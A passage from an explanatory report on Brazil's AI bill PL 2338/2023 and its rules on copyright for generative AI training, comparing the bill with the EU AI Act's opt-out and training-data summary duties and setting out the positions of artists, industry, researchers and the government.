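The government's complementary bill of December 2025 keeps the same basic design. Its main purpose is probably to protect the system from legal challenge. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, but a senator proposed PL 2338/2023. If Congress passed only the senator's bill, companies could challenge the ANPD's new powers in court. Passing only the president's bill would leave Brazil with a network of AI regulators but without the general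 AI law they are supposed to enforce.

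## Generative AI and copyright

Hartmann testified seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His known comments on generative AI, which produces text, images or music, date from 2024 and concern the data companies use to train it. Most are in his editorial with Tito Rendas, and the rest in his interview with Insper.

Training raises a copyright problem because a company usually has to copy works before a model can learn from them. Brazil's current copyright law requires the author's prior and express permission for copying. Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society, quoted this rule in slides for a hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados.

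### The two European duties

Rendas and Hartmann (2024) wrote *From Brussels to Brasília* after EU governments had approved a compromise text of the AI Act in February 2024, but before the final vote. They thought Brazil's Senate might vote on PL 2338/2023 by the middle of that year, but that Congress might need a few more years to finish. The Senate did not vote by then, and Congress has not yet finished.

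The editorial recommends two EU duties as a source of ideas for Brazil. Both apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and both depend on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, in two situations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access, including a company, mine works unless the rights holder has opted out. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, notes that lawyers now mostly accept that training generative models counts as mining, although some still dispute it.

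Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. These duties support each other, because an opt-out is of little use to a rights holder who can't tell whether companies respect it. But the summary only has to describe the main collections of data, so a novelist usually can't tell from it whether a model was trained on her book.

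Under article 4, a company with lawful access needs permission only if the rights holder has opted out. Cordeiro's article for Insper overstates the first duty by describing it as a need to get specific authorisation from rights holders.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce both duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the Commission's AI Office checks that a provider has a policy and a summary but does not go through the training data work by work. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to say how much this will protect authors.

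Another recital says that anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect opt-outs, wherever the model was trained. Rendas and Hartmann wrote that only time would tell how successful, or how naive, this attempt would be. Their caution makes sense, because copyright law normally applies country by country and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. But the EU has some leverage, since few large providers would want to give up the European market.

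They recommended the European summary to remedy the "timid" level of detail in Brazil's disclosure rules. Hartmann went a little further in the interview, saying that if Europe had found a solution that protects authors, other countries should follow it through legislation or court decisions.

They were judging an early draft. Until April 2024, the bill's copyright provisions dealt mainly with data mining. Brazilian senators then began adding rules on disclosure, opt-outs and payment, according to Rocha de Souza and Schirru (2024) in *Regulating AI and Copyright in Brazil*.

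### What the Senate approved

Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian bar institute, reproduces the approved copyright rules in a July 2026 submission (Gandelman (2026), in *Indicação 76/2026*). Article 62 requires any developer that uses protected works to publish a summary of them on an accessible website. This duty covers more developers than the European one, which is limited to general-purpose models. But the bill leaves the level of detail to a later regulation and protects trade secrets. The Senate therefore adopted the kind of summary Rendas and Hartmann wanted but did not resolve their complaint.

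Article 63 lets research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works to research and develop AI systems. They must have lawful access, have no commercial purpose, use only what they need and avoid competing with the normal sale of the works. They must also store copies securely and may not distribute them. Institutions with ties to a for-profit AI supplier cannot use the exception.

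Articles 64 and 65 apply to everyone else. Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works in developing AI. If they do so after training, the company may still owe damages. However, the bill doesn't explain how to register an objection, and unlike European law, these articles don't require companies to have a policy for finding opt-outs.

Article 65 goes well beyond the two duties in the editorial by requiring companies to pay for the works they use. Rights holders can negotiate directly or through collective societies, or agree to free use. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the company's size and how much the system's output competes with the original works.

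It is unclear how these articles fit with existing law. If a company already needs permission to copy a work, the author shouldn't have to opt out. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes the bill as requiring both consent and payment for commercial training. But a company could argue that article 64 replaces prior consent with a right to object, which would give authors payment but weaken their control. *AI Regulation, Copyright, and Data Mining* (2026), a journal article on the approved text, explores another reading, in which the bill creates new "AI usage rights" separate from the right to control copying. It also finds that the bill's definitions and scope are inconsistent across provisions.

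The bill also requires developers of generative systems to carry out a preliminary risk assessment, and systems that use someone's image or voice must respect that person's rights under the Civil Code. The Federal Senate's committee added a duty for developers of general-purpose and generative AI with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect society widely. They would have to prepare technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies that distribute or use a system know how it works. Hartmann is not known to have commented on these rules.

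### One song under both sets of rules

Suppose a composer in Recife has transferred the economic rights in a song to a music publisher. Anyone can lawfully hear the song online, and an AI company copies it to train a music generator.

Under the EU rules, the company can use the song for free if the publisher hasn't opted out. Its public summary might mention the collection that contained the song, but probably not the song itself. If the publisher has opted out in a form that software can read, the company must leave the song out or negotiate a licence. The publisher could then charge for the song, though no EU rule sets a price. If the company ignores the opt-out, the Commission could fine it for failing to follow a proper policy, but the publisher would have to go to court for compensation.

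The song could also reach the company through someone else's dataset. Quintais discusses a 2024 case in which a Hamburg court allowed LAION, a non-profit, to use a photographer's picture under the research exception, although commercial companies also use LAION's datasets. The AI Act's copyright duties don't apply to an organisation like LAION unless it provides models.

Under the Brazilian bill, the publisher could likewise forbid the use. If it doesn't, and the company trains its model in Brazil, the company has to pay. If the two sides agree on R$1,000, the company pays that to the publisher, because article 65 gives the money to whoever holds the rights. The composer gets only what her contract with the publisher provides.

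If the company trains the model in the United States instead, the publisher may get nothing under the bill. Branco explained why at a hearing of Congress's media council on 3 August 2026, recorded in Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026). Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, the extent of protection depends on the law of the country where someone claims it. A Brazilian whose work a company uses abroad would therefore have to complain there, and might find that the use is legal. Rendas and Hartmann's doubt about Europe applies more strongly to Brazil, because a duty to pay gives companies more reason to train elsewhere than a duty to respect opt-outs.

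### Who should pay, and who would get the money

Artists argue that they should be paid because companies use their work without asking and then sell products that compete with them. The singer Marisa Monte has led musicians in support of the copyright rules. In April 2024, creative industry groups asked senators to require both payment and prior authorisation, in a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies. Payment is the only one of these that the approved text clearly requires.

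The Brazilian Software Association and agribusiness groups want Congress to copy the EU's opt-out model or drop the copyright rules. They argue that otherwise companies will train models abroad and sell the products in Brazil. According to The Rio Times, the government has set aside R$23 billion for a plan that includes computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language models, and it also offers tax incentives for data centres. Industry groups see little point in building data centres if training models in them would be too expensive.

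Branco shares some of these concerns, although he calls the aim of paying rights holders praiseworthy. He told the council that big technology companies could afford licences while start-ups might have to leave the market. He suggested charging smaller developers less or phasing in payment. The bill already allows the price to reflect a company's size, but a start-up would still have to negotiate with many rights holders.

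The warning about investment is plausible, but neither Branco nor The Rio Times estimates what payment would cost or how much training would leave Brazil. Article 65 could also make the cost much lower than critics suggest, because it limits payment to rights holders who live in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable payment rule, so most European and American rights holders would probably get nothing. This limit would also make Brazilian works more expensive to use than foreign ones. A company might therefore leave them out, which would hurt both local artists and the Portuguese-language models that the government wants.

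Rocha de Souza and Schirru doubted that authors and artists would receive fair payment, because intermediaries often own the economic rights. They were writing about a draft from July 2024, but under the approved text, payment still goes to whoever holds those rights.

Schirru repeated the concern at the August 2026 hearing. *Audiência Pública*, Schirru's slides for the hearing, proposes a levy on large commercial providers of generative AI, possibly based on their revenue. The money would support creative workers, cultural projects and public AI research. A levy could reach people whom no licence covers, and it wouldn't depend on where a company trained its model. But it would weaken the link between using a particular work and paying its author.

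### Research and journalism

Rocha de Souza and Schirru also thought the July 2024 draft restricted research too much. They distinguished ordinary research from research that uses AI as a tool, research that advances computer science, and research into the problems of AI systems. A historian who searches thousands of newspapers for patterns isn't competing with them, so she shouldn't face the same rules as a company that trains a chatbot. The approved exception still refers to "research and development of AI systems", so it's unclear whether it covers the historian.

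At the hearing, Schirru cited a 2021 study by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, which found that data mining made up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need rights holders' express consent for it. This supports a broad exception, though other differences between the countries could explain the finding. Schirru still wanted large commercial companies to pay, with universities and journalists exempt.

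The exception stopped covering journalists shortly before the Senate vote. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais no uso* reported that Gomes's version still covered journalism after social media algorithms had been removed from the high-risk list. The approved text doesn't, although The Rio Times lists journalists among those who could use works for free. Schirru wanted to add journalists back, and gave the example of Aos Fatos, a fact-checking organisation that searches social media and public sources for phrases common in disinformation.

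News publishers also want payment for what AI systems do after training, because readers may never visit a newspaper's website if a chatbot summarises the article. Marcos Alves de Souza, the Culture Ministry's copyright secretary, told the council that visits to news sites from search engines had fallen from over 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion in the year to May 2025. His figures, in Conselho de Comunicação Social's *Impactos na comunicação social do PL 2338/2023* (2026), don't show how much of the fall was due to AI. Copyright may not help publishers much here because, as Branco pointed out, it doesn't protect the facts that reporters spend most of their money uncovering.

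### What the Chamber could change

The government wants to keep and strengthen the copyright rules. Souza's slides list its proposals to Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur. Individual creators would have a right to payment that they couldn't sign away, and collective societies would negotiate for them and for small companies. Payment would be due whenever a system is on the Brazilian market, even if the company trained it abroad. The government also wants licences for the commercial use of AI output and a ban on retaliation against rights holders who opt out.

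These proposals would help the composer in Recife more than the approved text does. Charging for access to the Brazilian market would also remove much of the incentive to train models abroad, and the EU uses the same leverage. But Branco warned that applying Brazilian law to foreign training could cause problems under international law, and it would still leave small companies with licensing costs.

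Others want to remove some of the rules. At a hearing in September 2025, Dalton Morato asked the Chamber of Deputies to delete the research exception. By July 2026, according to Gandelman, the Chamber was discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright section. Deleting the whole section might disappoint the companies that asked for it, because existing copyright law would still apply. The Culture Ministry believes that using journalism for training without permission already violates at least seven provisions of that law. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI, and the case ended in a negotiation.

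Deletion would also leave researchers without the proposed exception. In early 2025, the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *200 Bills and Counting* found fourteen bills in Congress on generative AI and copyright. Six would require payment for training, but only PL 2338/2023 dealt with exceptions for uses such as research.

Ribeiro had still not presented his report when the media council met in August. By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
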